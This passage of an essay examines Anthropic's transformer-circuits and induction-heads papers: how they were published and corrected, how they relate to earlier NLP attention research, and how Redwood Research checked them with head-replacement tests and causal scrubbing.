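The induction-heads paper comes with a table of results for all 34 models, which would be awkward to print. Anthropic posted a PDF of the paper in September 2022 to arXiv, the free repository where most machine learning researchers put their papers, and recommended the web version on the first page. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was delighted that two later Anthropic papers came as web pages with linkable sections and interactive diagrams, and asked for more papers in this format.

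Readers can check the work only in part, though. The diagrams show what Anthropic computed. The team released PySvelte, its library for making interactive visualisations, but only described Garcon, the tool it used to look inside its models. Scherlis and Lieberum had to work with other models, so they could test whether induction heads appear elsewhere, but not whether Anthropic had made a mistake in its calculations.

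The freedom to publish unfinished arguments is harder to judge. Olsson and colleagues wanted to set a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it is not conclusive, because they expected interpretability to produce a lot of it. Referees often ask for more experiments or a smaller claim, and a strict one might have delayed the hypothesis about large models for a year, which would have been a loss because other researchers couldn't have tested it in the meantime. But Olsson and colleagues also graded their own evidence, and a referee could have asked whether purely correlational evidence deserved a "medium" grade for the majority claim in large models. The paper could have been published early and still had its grades checked independently, but the website didn't provide that check.

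### The bug in the composition diagram

An error in the framework paper is a good test of these arguments because it affected one of the paper's central figures and the authors publicly explained how it happened.

The figure shows how much each second-layer head reads of what each first-layer head wrote. For K-composition, where the first head's output affects the second head's keys, the measure is

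$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

The double bars with an F mean the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's overall size by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the product is large compared with the two matrices being multiplied, the second head is reading directions that the first head writes to. The authors then subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes.

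These matrices are big, but each is the product of two thin ones. A typical head in the paper's models works with 64 dimensions, while a full table from tokens to tokens has about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. The team therefore wrote a library that stores a chain of thin matrices and multiplies them in whichever order takes the least computation. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a programmer who needs only those can move a matrix from one end of the chain to the other and work with a 64 by 64 matrix instead of the full table.

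The library used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it fails. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$AB$ is all zeros, while $BA$ equals $A$. Both have a trace of zero and only zero eigenvalues, so the shortcut is harmless for those. But the norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1.

In the framework paper, the norm should have been that of

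$$W_Q^{h_2 T}\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1}$$

The library moved either the query matrix from the front to the back or the value matrix from the back to the front, and took the norm of the result. According to Olah's correction, for an induction head and a previous-token head, this norm measures how heavily the induction head's query draws on the directions that the previous-token head writes to. An induction head needs this because it has to match the current token against a record of an earlier one. The faulty measure therefore gave very high values for induction and filtered out most other composition.

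The bug made the figure agree better with the explanation that followed it, in which one previous-token head feeds a few induction heads and almost nothing else happens between the layers. That made the error less likely to be caught, since people tend to recheck results that look wrong.

The previous-token head keeps its main role in the corrected figure. Olah notes that the extra composition, between two of the induction heads and another first-layer head, fits the paper's existing report that induction heads in other models often use more than the minimal circuit.

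Olah writes that the bug affected only this one diagram, and the other evidence mostly supports this. The test on repeated random tokens directly measured where heads attended. The eigenvalue test used the shortcut only where it is valid. The authors had picked the induction heads for that test because of their high K-composition, presumably as measured by the faulty code, but that can't explain why the eigenvalues were positive, because changing the sign of every entry in a matrix reverses the sign of all its eigenvalues but leaves its norm the same.

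The claim that V-composition hardly matters in this model also had separate support, from a measurement of how much it improves the predictions that did not use the Frobenius norm. The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns and ran it again with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output but adding nothing from the heads to the residual stream. In the next run they added the saved outputs, so the predictions included the effect of each head acting alone. A further run included the paths through two heads in succession, which lowered the loss only slightly.

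However, this procedure freezes the attention patterns, so it cannot detect Q- and K-composition, which work by changing where a head attends. The paper relied on the diagram for its claim that there was almost no such composition beyond the one previous-token head, and the correction weakens that claim.

The episode doesn't prove whether open publication works, because the record doesn't show who found the bug. Olah writes only that "we became aware of a bug". The acknowledgements credit Ken Kahn and Tuomas Oikarinen with spotting typos and Matthew Rahtz with reporting broken links, but nobody with finding the bug. An outside reader may have caught it, or a colleague at Anthropic may have noticed it while reusing the library.

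Referees would probably have missed the mistake, because it was in the code and the formula printed under the diagram was correct. To find it, they would have needed the model's weights and a separate implementation.

The correction is unusually frank. A notice appears directly above the diagram, and the comment below the article shows the old and new versions and guesses at how the programmer made the mistake. But the authors did not change the surrounding text, including the claim under the diagram that there is significant composition with only one first-layer head.

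### A correction that went the wrong way

A smaller revision to the induction-heads paper made its definition of prefix matching worse. Olsson and colleagues changed the definition in two places on September 20, 2022, and their change log describes this as fixing an error. The definition originally had an induction head attending to earlier tokens "preceded by the current token", but the revision changed this to tokens *followed by* the current token.

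The old wording was right. When the model reaches the second "D" in the *Harry Potter* example, the head attends to "urs", which was preceded by "D". Under the new definition, it would attend to the token before the first "D". The paper's introduction still has the correct version, and the sentence after the definition says that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, so few readers will have been misled. The same revision left the subtraction reversed in the definition of the in-context learning score.

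Neither error affects a result, but both show that authors who can edit a paper at any time may introduce new mistakes, and that nobody is responsible for checking their edits.

### Citing a website

The framework paper does not seem to be on arXiv, and there is no sign that the authors submitted it to a journal or conference. Its suggested citation lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal and gives a web address instead of the kind of permanent identifier that Distill gave its articles.

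Researchers have cited the framework paper anyway. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a later article on the same site that Anthropic also posted to arXiv, lists it as HTML. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) still cites both the framework and induction-head papers as publications of the Thread. Distill's editors seem to have been right that many researchers don't much care about the venue when they want to use an idea. But someone who searches only arXiv or conference proceedings will miss the framework paper, and an outsider can't tell from a citation whether anyone has checked the work.

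At least some academics seem to have noticed these two papers, despite the complaint that they never saw this research because it circulated on blogs and forums. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the history from the side of NLP interpretability, the older academic study of language models' internals. They call the vision work in Distill a series of "blogposts" and regret that the new movement came into language research without engaging the community already there. But they write that the discovery of induction heads excited that community.

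Their criticism is stronger when it concerns how much earlier research the authors were obliged to read. Elhage and colleagues discuss some earlier research on attention heads, but refer readers to a review article for the rest because they could not do justice to it. A referee from the field would probably have wanted more. According to Distill, one benefit of journal review is that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. The induction-heads paper had informal feedback from academics in the field, but such feedback puts much less pressure on authors than a referee who can recommend rejection.

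### Conferences and continuous review

Most researchers in the field later presented their work at conferences. In 2023 the International Conference on Learning Representations published Nanda's analysis of the network that learned modular addition and a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of a circuit in GPT-2 small. A year later the International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

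Anthropic's team kept publishing on its website and added short notes on work in progress. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), it asks researchers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists a new research article from July 2026. Most of the researchers who moved to publishing at conferences were outside Anthropic, though some, like Nanda, had worked on the original papers.

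Peer review has not settled the field's disputes either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers on how a small network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Both looked credible, but they reached contradictory conclusions. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. The referees could not have seen this because each set of them judged only one paper, at one point in time.

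In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed adding a permanent public review that runs alongside official peer review. They observe that researchers already do a lot of this work, but in forum comments, Twitter threads and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear. In one of their examples, a researcher retested the circuit in GPT-2 small with a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a comment on a LessWrong post, so anyone who read only the conference paper would not know about it.

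They want a shared platform where people can attach replications, negative results and objections to a specific claim or plot at any time, either by name or anonymously. Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for checking experiments. The platform would also record which claims depend on others and, when a claim fails, warn people who follow the claims that depend on it. This would have helped with the framework paper, where a link between the sentence about composition and the diagram would have flagged the sentence when the diagram changed.

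Lan and colleagues consider the community's informal start healthy for a new field, though they do not discuss either the 2021 or the 2022 paper. They want findings to be trustworthy enough for uses such as medicine, where someone has to decide whether to rely on them. To show what an audit might involve, they imagine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors fix the exact version of the model and the code, reproduce the main plots, and then find that several supposedly important components stop mattering under a better metric.

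An audit like this could have caught the bug in the composition diagram only if the auditors had written their own code, because rerunning Anthropic's library would have reproduced the faulty figure.

The proposal in some ways revives what Distill hoped for in 2021. Its editors had found that reviewers worked much harder when they believed a paper mattered and their review would count as a scientific contribution, and they wanted review to concentrate on important and controversial work. It is unclear who would do the reviewing. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's results currently brings little prestige, and suggest public portfolios of reviews as a reward. They had not yet recruited any users.

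## NLP researchers and the dispute over novelty

When the framework paper came out, academics had been publishing studies of attention heads for more than two years. Most of them worked in natural language processing (NLP), published through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and most often studied BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT has much the same attention layers as GPT-3, but it processes text in both directions and is trained to fill in masked words. Some of these academics later complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers kept rediscovering their results. Whether the complaint is fair to the two Anthropic papers depends on what NLP researchers had already found.

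### Attention heads before 2021

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether each of BERT's 144 attention heads tracked grammar. Using newspaper sentences annotated by linguists, they checked whether grammar connected each word to the word a head attended to most from it. Given a direct object, one head attended most to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. Given a determiner such as "the", another attended most to its noun 94.3% of the time. No head did well on grammar in general, and the best scored 34.5% across all relations, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

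Two of their other findings resemble results in the framework paper. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, as the first half of an induction circuit must. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to a separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage, and a gradient measurement suggested that changing this attention would hardly affect the output. Clark and colleagues guessed that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply, much as an induction head attends to the marker at the start of a text.

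A month earlier, Voita, Talbot and colleagues had gone further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) and tested which heads a model needs. In the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, they found heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow grammatical relations, and one that picks out the rarest word in the sentence. They then attached a gate to every head and continued training with a penalty for each gate that stayed open. With 38 of 48 gates closed, English-to-Russian translation lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard quality score out of 100. The gates on heads with an identifiable function were the last to close. This is the same kind of test as the ablations in the induction-heads paper, but a looser one, because the surviving heads could have taken over work from the others during the extra training.

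*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) sorted BERT's attention maps into five recurring patterns and found that switching off some heads improved performance on a task by up to 3.2 points. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) found heads that specialized in particular dependencies but no generalist head, and warned that attention weights might not reveal much of what BERT knows about syntax. Olsson and colleagues cite Clark, Voita and Htut, so they knew this literature. The academics they thank for comments include Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the Htut paper.

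None of these studies describes an induction head, and their method would probably have missed one. They mostly checked attention against relations linguists had already named. An induction head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token. That token has no fixed grammatical relation to the current one, so an induction head would have scored badly on every relation tested. The closest thing in BERT was a head that attends from one mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention, and that seemed able to match synonyms. Like an induction head, it finds a match, but it attends to the match itself rather than the token after it.

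### Does attention explain anything?

NLP researchers also disagreed about whether attention weights were worth looking at. People often displayed the weights as if they showed which words mattered to a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found very different attention weights that produced the same prediction.

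Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. When they put the alternative weights into a simple diagnostic model, the weights performed poorly, so the original weights apparently contained something useful that the alternatives lacked. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

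Elhage and colleagues argued that in attention-only models, a head's attention pattern means what it appears to mean if the head acts alone, but may not if heads compose. Anyone who sees an induction head attend to "urs" in the *Harry Potter* passage can guess that the model is about to predict "urs". But the pattern doesn't show that an earlier previous-token head, whose own pattern looks trivial, helped determine where the induction head attends.

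They pointed out that gradients can mislead here too. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in a key barely changes the softmax output, so the gradient is close to zero and the decisive token looks unimportant. This complicates Jain and Wallace's use of gradients as a check on attention. The 2019 exchange was largely about recurrent networks, an older design, so the framework paper doesn't settle it. But the paper replaces a general question about attention with one that researchers can test in a given model, namely how much of the computation goes through composed heads.

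### The logit lens

Another precedent, the logit lens, came from outside academia. A pseudonymous writer proposed it on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The method takes the matrix that a GPT model uses to produce its logits and applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This gives a guess at what the model would predict if it stopped there, and in GPT-2 these guesses tend to turn gradually into the final prediction.

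The relation to the framework paper is easiest to see as a sum. Leave out layer normalisation, and write $x_0$ for the token's embedding and $o_k$ for whatever layer $k$ adds. Then

$$W_U x_\ell = W_U x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_U\, o_k$$

The logit lens gives the running total on the left. Elhage and colleagues considered their approach similar, but didn't think the residual stream was the fundamental object to study. They worked with the separate terms on the right and kept multiplying out until each term connected input tokens to output tokens. If the running total shows that the prediction changed at layer 12, the separate terms can show which head changed it and, in a model without MLP layers, what that head would do with other tokens.

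### Two derivations of the same sum

The closest precedent for the framework paper's mathematics appeared nine months earlier. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) asked why transformers need anything besides attention, and their answer begins with almost the same algebra.

They write a text as a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Like Elhage and colleagues, they replace the usual stacking of heads with a sum, and they merge each head's value and output matrices into one matrix, $W_h$. A layer's output, without biases, is then $\sum_h P_h X W_h$, where $P_h$ is the head's attention pattern. If layers of this kind follow one another, the brackets multiply out to

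$$X^L = \sum_{h_1,\ldots,h_L} (P^L_{h_L}\cdots P^1_{h_1})\; X\; (W^1_{h_1}\cdots W^L_{h_L})$$

Each term is a path that passes through one head per layer. A real transformer also lets information skip a layer, so Dong and colleagues add a head 0, which leaves its input unchanged because $P_0$ and $W_0$ are both the identity matrix.

For two layers, the framework paper has

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes (W_UW_{OV}^{h}W_E) + \sum_{h_1,h_2} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1})\otimes (W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E)$$

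where the first sum covers every head in either layer and the second covers every pair with one head in each. Set $L=2$ in the formula from Dong and colleagues, including head number 0, and the same terms appear. $P$ is $A$, and $W_h$ is the OV circuit. The matrices come in the opposite order because one paper stores tokens as rows and the other as columns. What Elhage and colleagues write with a tensor product, Dong and colleagues write by multiplying $X$ on the left to mix tokens and on the right to change each token's vector.

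The first real difference is that Elhage and colleagues attach the embedding $W_E$ and the final matrix $W_U$ to the two ends of each path. Every term then runs from vocabulary entry to vocabulary entry, so a person can look up what it does to a particular word. Dong and colleagues didn't need this, because they wanted to prove something about all trained models rather than interpret one.

"Attention Is Not All You Need" proved that attention alone makes all tokens alike. A head averages vectors, which shrinks the differences between them, and the shrinking accelerates with each layer. Attention scores multiply two tokens' vectors together. When the vectors differ only by a small amount $r$, the larger terms in the scores either cancel or have the same effect whichever token is doing the attending, so the weights vary between attending tokens only by order $r^2$. Averaging vectors that differ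 by $r$ with weights that vary by $r^2$ leaves differences of order $r^3$. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. Skip connections prevent this by providing a path that avoids every head and leaves the input intact.

The second difference matters more for induction heads. In the formula above, the attention patterns are simply given. Dong and colleagues note that they depend on the input, and leave it there. Elhage and colleagues also multiply out the scores that produce the patterns. Suppose that when the second layer begins, the vector at position $i$ is $e_i + r_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $r_i$ is whatever the first-layer heads wrote there. The score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is then

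$$(e_i+r_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+r_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}e_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}r_j$$

The second term on the right is K-composition, which an induction head uses. At the second "D", $e_i$ encodes "D", and at "urs", $r_j$ records that the previous token was "D". Dong and colleagues also expand the scores, but they split each vector into a part that all tokens share and a remainder, as their proof requires, and that split can't be used to identify what each head wrote.

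Elhage and colleagues conceded that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel". They named work by Dong and colleagues, which shares the structure of their path expansion of the logits, as the most striking earlier example. Where they found no source for an observation, they assumed that researchers who think hard about transformers already knew it. They described their contribution as using this mathematics to reverse engineer models and explain them from input to output, whereas earlier work had described attention patterns.

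The framework paper's account of its overlap with Dong and colleagues is accurate, and if anything a little modest. The expansion the two papers share covers V-composition, which turned out to contribute little in the two-layer model. The discovery of induction heads depended on the other expansion, which Dong and colleagues don't have. But path expansion did not originate in the framework paper, as the paper itself explains. Dong and colleagues had already published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021.

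The two groups also agree on the importance of short paths, though neither set out to check the other's work. A network with two layers of 12 heads has one path through no heads, 24 through one head and 144 through two. Dong and colleagues expected trained networks to rely mainly on the short paths, and Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head paths barely lowered the loss. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since two layers leave little room for repeated averaging to do damage.

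### "Mechanistic?"

The fullest account from the NLP side is the 2024 essay "Mechanistic?" by Saphra and Wiegreffe. Wiegreffe co-wrote the 2019 reply in the attention debate, and both reviewed papers for BlackboxNLP, the workshop that has served their field since 2018.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe begin "Mechanistic?" (2024) by observing that researchers disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. They identify four uses of the term. The strictest covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A looser one covers any research on a model's internals. The term can also mean whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, or all interpretability research. The third meaning, they note, depends on who wrote a paper, not on its methods.

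They trace the confusion to a move from vision to language. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while he was working on image models, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels a network supposedly relied on. Many of his colleagues distrusted these maps, and he wanted a name that would get sceptics to look again at his work. The name marked a real difference in vision, but NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods and were already studying attention, neurons and the geometry of activations. Olah's team kept the name when it turned to language models in 2021, although the contrast with saliency maps no longer applied.

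Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the induction-head work with interpreting the interaction between pairs of heads, whereas earlier researchers had characterised predictable heads one at a time. But they conclude that in language, unlike in vision, the movement's goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field".

The papers can continue earlier NLP research and still contain discoveries. The description of them as a continuation fits the induction-heads paper better than the framework paper. Removing heads to see the effect, scoring heads for a behaviour and following a model through training all had precedents in NLP. The framework paper's method of multiplying a model's weights into readable tables, without running the model on any text, is much further from what Clark, Voita or Kovaleva did. This method has also been the hardest part of the programme to apply to large models,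 so the work that followed may look more continuous with NLP than the 2021 paper does.

Their induction-head example also contains a small slip, or at least an unusual choice. They describe some heads that search for an earlier "A" and others that attend to the token after it. In the framework paper's mechanism, the induction head does the searching. Their description is closer to the alternative that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2.

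They add that some researchers now want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the whole causal path from input to output, and that induction heads would fail this test because they are only one component. That is right for large models, but it understates what the framework paper achieved for the two-layer attention-only model, where it explains both how the head finds the match and how copying raises the correct token's logit.

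### The complaints of 2023

By 2023, NLP researchers were complaining in public, mostly on Twitter. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several of them, and introduce their posts as expressing frustration with people who didn't know the literature from before Anthropic's 2021 articles. Most of the posts were clearly not about those articles, though a hurried reader could conclude that they were.

Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, is the only one of the five main critics who names the work he is criticizing. That work, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, is about interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations. Belinkov called it important, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Neither Zou nor Hendrycks co-wrote either of the two Anthropic papers.

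Shauli Ravfogel objected to a post because he thought others had already published its claims, apart from "the autoencoder bit". An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input, and researchers in 2023 were using sparse ones to split a model's activations into more readable parts. Neither the framework paper nor the induction-heads paper uses one. Anthropic published a prominent article on sparse autoencoders that year, so he may have been objecting to later work by the same team.

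Yoav Artzi wrote that a result reminded him of an example about Florida in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, and that the ability was probably not new even if current models were much better at it. He didn't name the result, but he was discussing distributional semantics, the study of how a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. That subject has little to do with how attention heads compose. (Elhage and colleagues also cite Levy and Goldberg, to draw a parallel between early word vectors and their own model with no layers.) Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The framework paper deliberately avoided probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property out of a model's activations.

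Michael Saxon's complaint is the only one broad enough to include the two papers, though he named no paper. He wrote that many people who study large language models don't meaningfully engage with the ACL literature. He also partly blamed his own field, whose rules made it harder for young researchers to post and publicise their papers before review. The ACL has since changed those rules.

One anonymous account did name Anthropic, and said the company should connect its interpretability research to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many signals from few measurements. That is good advice for Anthropic's later work on how networks store more features than they have neurons, but it isn't obviously relevant to induction heads.

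No public complaint in this collection can be tied to either paper, and the case against them is more indirect. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who treats the framework paper as the beginning of the subject may never follow its references to older studies. The paper's authors can't do much about that, although one of them, Neel Nanda, wrote one of the best-known guides. In it he credited activation patching, a method of copying activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020.

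NLP researchers had learned from experience that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they had spent years developing better baselines. The dispute is about more than credit, because a group that reinvents probing without reading this literature will probably make the same mistake. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, made a similar charge of isolation at greater length, and he did discuss Anthropic's work.

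### The replies

The usual defence is that mechanistic interpretability has a different goal. Bereska and Gavves, in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), write that the field stands out mainly for its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its AI safety motivation. Elhage and colleagues had earlier made a narrower version of this point, calling the difference between their work and previous studies of attention heads "a matter of goals".

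The goal of reconstructing a whole computation is a good reply to the charge that the framework paper repeated Clark or Voita, because it requires asking how heads combine, which the BERT studies mostly did not do. It is a poor reply to Belinkov or Andreas, because a different goal doesn't make an old method new or justify skipping the papers that explain where the method fails. It is also hard to separate this work from earlier research by its goal, because nobody has completely reverse engineered a large language model.

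Others have argued that restating known facts in a better form is valuable in itself. Elhage and colleagues say so about their own mathematics, and the comparison with Dong and colleagues supports them, since the same sum led Dong's group to a theorem about depth and Elhage's to a readable circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports a broader argument from defenders of the movement, who claimed that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to productive dialogue, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for much of the history, so their account is not independent.

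On the NLP side, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with the field's sudden popularity and say nobody should take for granted the energy and opportunities they brought. They quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who asked people about to start a PhD which area excited them most and overwhelmingly heard "mechanistic interpretability". Charities concerned with AI risk have also paid out millions in research grants. This popularity and funding help explain why academics who thought the ideas weren't new began to use the label anyway.

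### One label, several venues

Belinkov also tried to bring the two groups together. He publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches, and he helped organise BlackboxNLP 2023 in Singapore on December 7. The day ended with an hour-long panel, according to the proceedings, *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2023). The organisers invited researchers from the newer community to take part, and the panel discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community's efforts to engage with peer review had gone into general machine learning conferences rather than specialised NLP venues.

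The rest of that day's programme makes the two groups look less separate. The call for papers listed mechanistic interpretability as a topic. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg had a talk in the first session, and one of the two invited lectures had "mechanistic interpretability" in its title. But on their slides for the next year's workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP despite the outreach.

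The groups have mixed more easily in newer settings. The organisers of ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024 included Nanda and Mor Geva, who had published on the internals of transformers at NLP conferences, and David Bau of Northeastern University gave the opening talk. All three also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long agenda for the field, with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper defines "mechanistic" by subject, as work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise, and cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for the cultural reasons behind the name. It includes probes in the field. It also warns that attention patterns can mislead, citing Jain and Wallace's result from the NLP debate of 2019.

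Some researchers even apply the label to work that predates it. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports that "mechanistic interpretability consistently finds" heads that specialise in linguistic relations, and cites Clark and colleagues. Their study appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2019, the year before Olah's team first used the term in public. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that many authors now also classify probing as a method of mechanistic interpretability, although it is much older than the movement.

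Using the same label hasn't given researchers a common record of their work, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned that the label could hide a division that still leads people to duplicate research. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues found that researchers were still recording many of their checks on each other's results in forum comments and private messages, where people who read only conference papers would not see them.

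## Redwood Research's checks of the small-model results

Many of the checks on the two Anthropic papers also appeared as comments and forum posts. The most detailed came from Redwood Research, where Adam Scherlis worked, and concerned the results that had looked safest. Anthropic's researchers had found the induction mechanism in the weights of small attention-only models and graded their evidence for these models "strong, causal". Redwood's researchers accepted that induction heads exist, but wanted to know how much of the heads' behavior the published mechanism explains.

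### Replacing a head's attention with a rule

Scherlis described the first check in the comment that Olsson and colleagues invited him to write. Redwood had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, with previous-token heads in the first layer, roughly as the framework paper describes. Scherlis took one head at a time and replaced its attention scores with scores that follow a simple rule. He left the rest of the model alone and measured how much worse it predicted. A raw change in loss is hard to judge, so he compared it with the change from removing the head altogether:

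$$\text{loss difference recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100% means that the model performs as well with the rule as with the head's real attention, and 0% means that it performs no better than it would without the head. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, rises to 3.20 without the head, and is 3.07 when the rule determines where the head attends. The rule has then removed 0.13 of the 0.20 increase, for a score of 65%.

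The rule for the previous-token head was to attend only to the previous token, which recovered 99%. The rule for the induction head was to attend to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which recovered about 65%. Scherlis noticed that the heads also matched pairs of tokens, so that after a second "A B" they attended to whatever had followed the first "A B". Adding these longer matches to the rule recovered another 10%.

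Longer matches help because many tokens are common. The token "the" may already have occurred fifty times with a different next word each time, and matching only on "the" gives a head no basis for choosing among them. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, favored the most recent candidate, while others favored the first or took into account which tokens had come before.

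So the simple description fits the previous-token head almost perfectly and the induction head fairly well. This slightly overstates the fit, because the rule replaced only the head's choice of where to attend. The model's own weights still determined what the head copied, and Scherlis noted that the copying included some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings.

In his comment, Tom Lieberum examined a different question, whether induction heads exist in models that Anthropic didn't train. He applied the paper's behavioural definition to GPT-2 and EleutherAI's open model GPT-Neo, and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. He used the *Harry Potter* passage with its first paragraph repeated. In GPT2-XL, head 20 of layer 21 attended from almost every token in the repetition to the token that followed it in the original. Head 0 of layer 12 did the same in the 2.7-billion-parameter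 GPT-Neo. Lieberum had also found that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, barely long enough to contain the pattern.

Lieberum's result shows that the behaviour is common, but not how the heads produce it or how much the models depend on them. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months doing interpretability research at Redwood, says that readers easily miss this difference. He points out that the framework paper's mechanism and the later behavioural definition rest on different evidence. Someone who hears that GPT-2 has induction heads may wrongly conclude that researchers know how they work.

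### How causal scrubbing works

In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a much stricter test. The paper criticized researchers for judging their explanations of neural networks with whatever test seemed suitable, and argued for a standard procedure that anyone could derive from the explanation itself.

Any explanation of a network implies that some things don't matter. If a component really ignores part of its input, then changing that part should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes every such change that the explanation allows:

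1. The researchers write the explanation as a diagram that shows which components matter, what each of them reads and what it computes.
2. Where the diagram treats a component as irrelevant, they replace its activation with the one it has on a randomly chosen other input.
3. Where a component matters, they take its activation from another input for which, according to the diagram, it computes the same result.
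4. They make all these replacements at once, working back from the output to the input, and measure the average loss over many examples.

Redwood's introductory example is a network that takes three numbers as input. The proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second, and the output depends on whether at least one check succeeds. The third number and component C don't matter. If this is right, then when the input is (5, 6, 7), component A can use its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Component B can't, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. Component C can use its activation from any input. If these substitutions make the network perform worse, the explanation is incomplete.

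Olsson and colleagues had tested heads by setting their output to zero. Redwood's researchers thought this measured the wrong thing. Later parts of a network may depend on the usual level of a component's output even when that output contains no information about the current text, and they may never otherwise receive a value of zero. Replacing the output with an activation from another text keeps the usual size and variation but removes any connection to the right answer.

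### From 35% to 86%

Redwood tried the method on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The researchers identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from their attention patterns. They measured loss only after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than a simple table of which token follows which. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each example, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses it.

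When the two induction heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation therefore had 0.053 to recover.

The researchers began with what they called a naive hypothesis, which is essentially the mechanism from the *Harry Potter* example. It makes a claim about each input to an induction head:

- The queries come only from the embedding of the current token.
- The keys come only from the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back.
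- The values come only from the embedding of the attended token.

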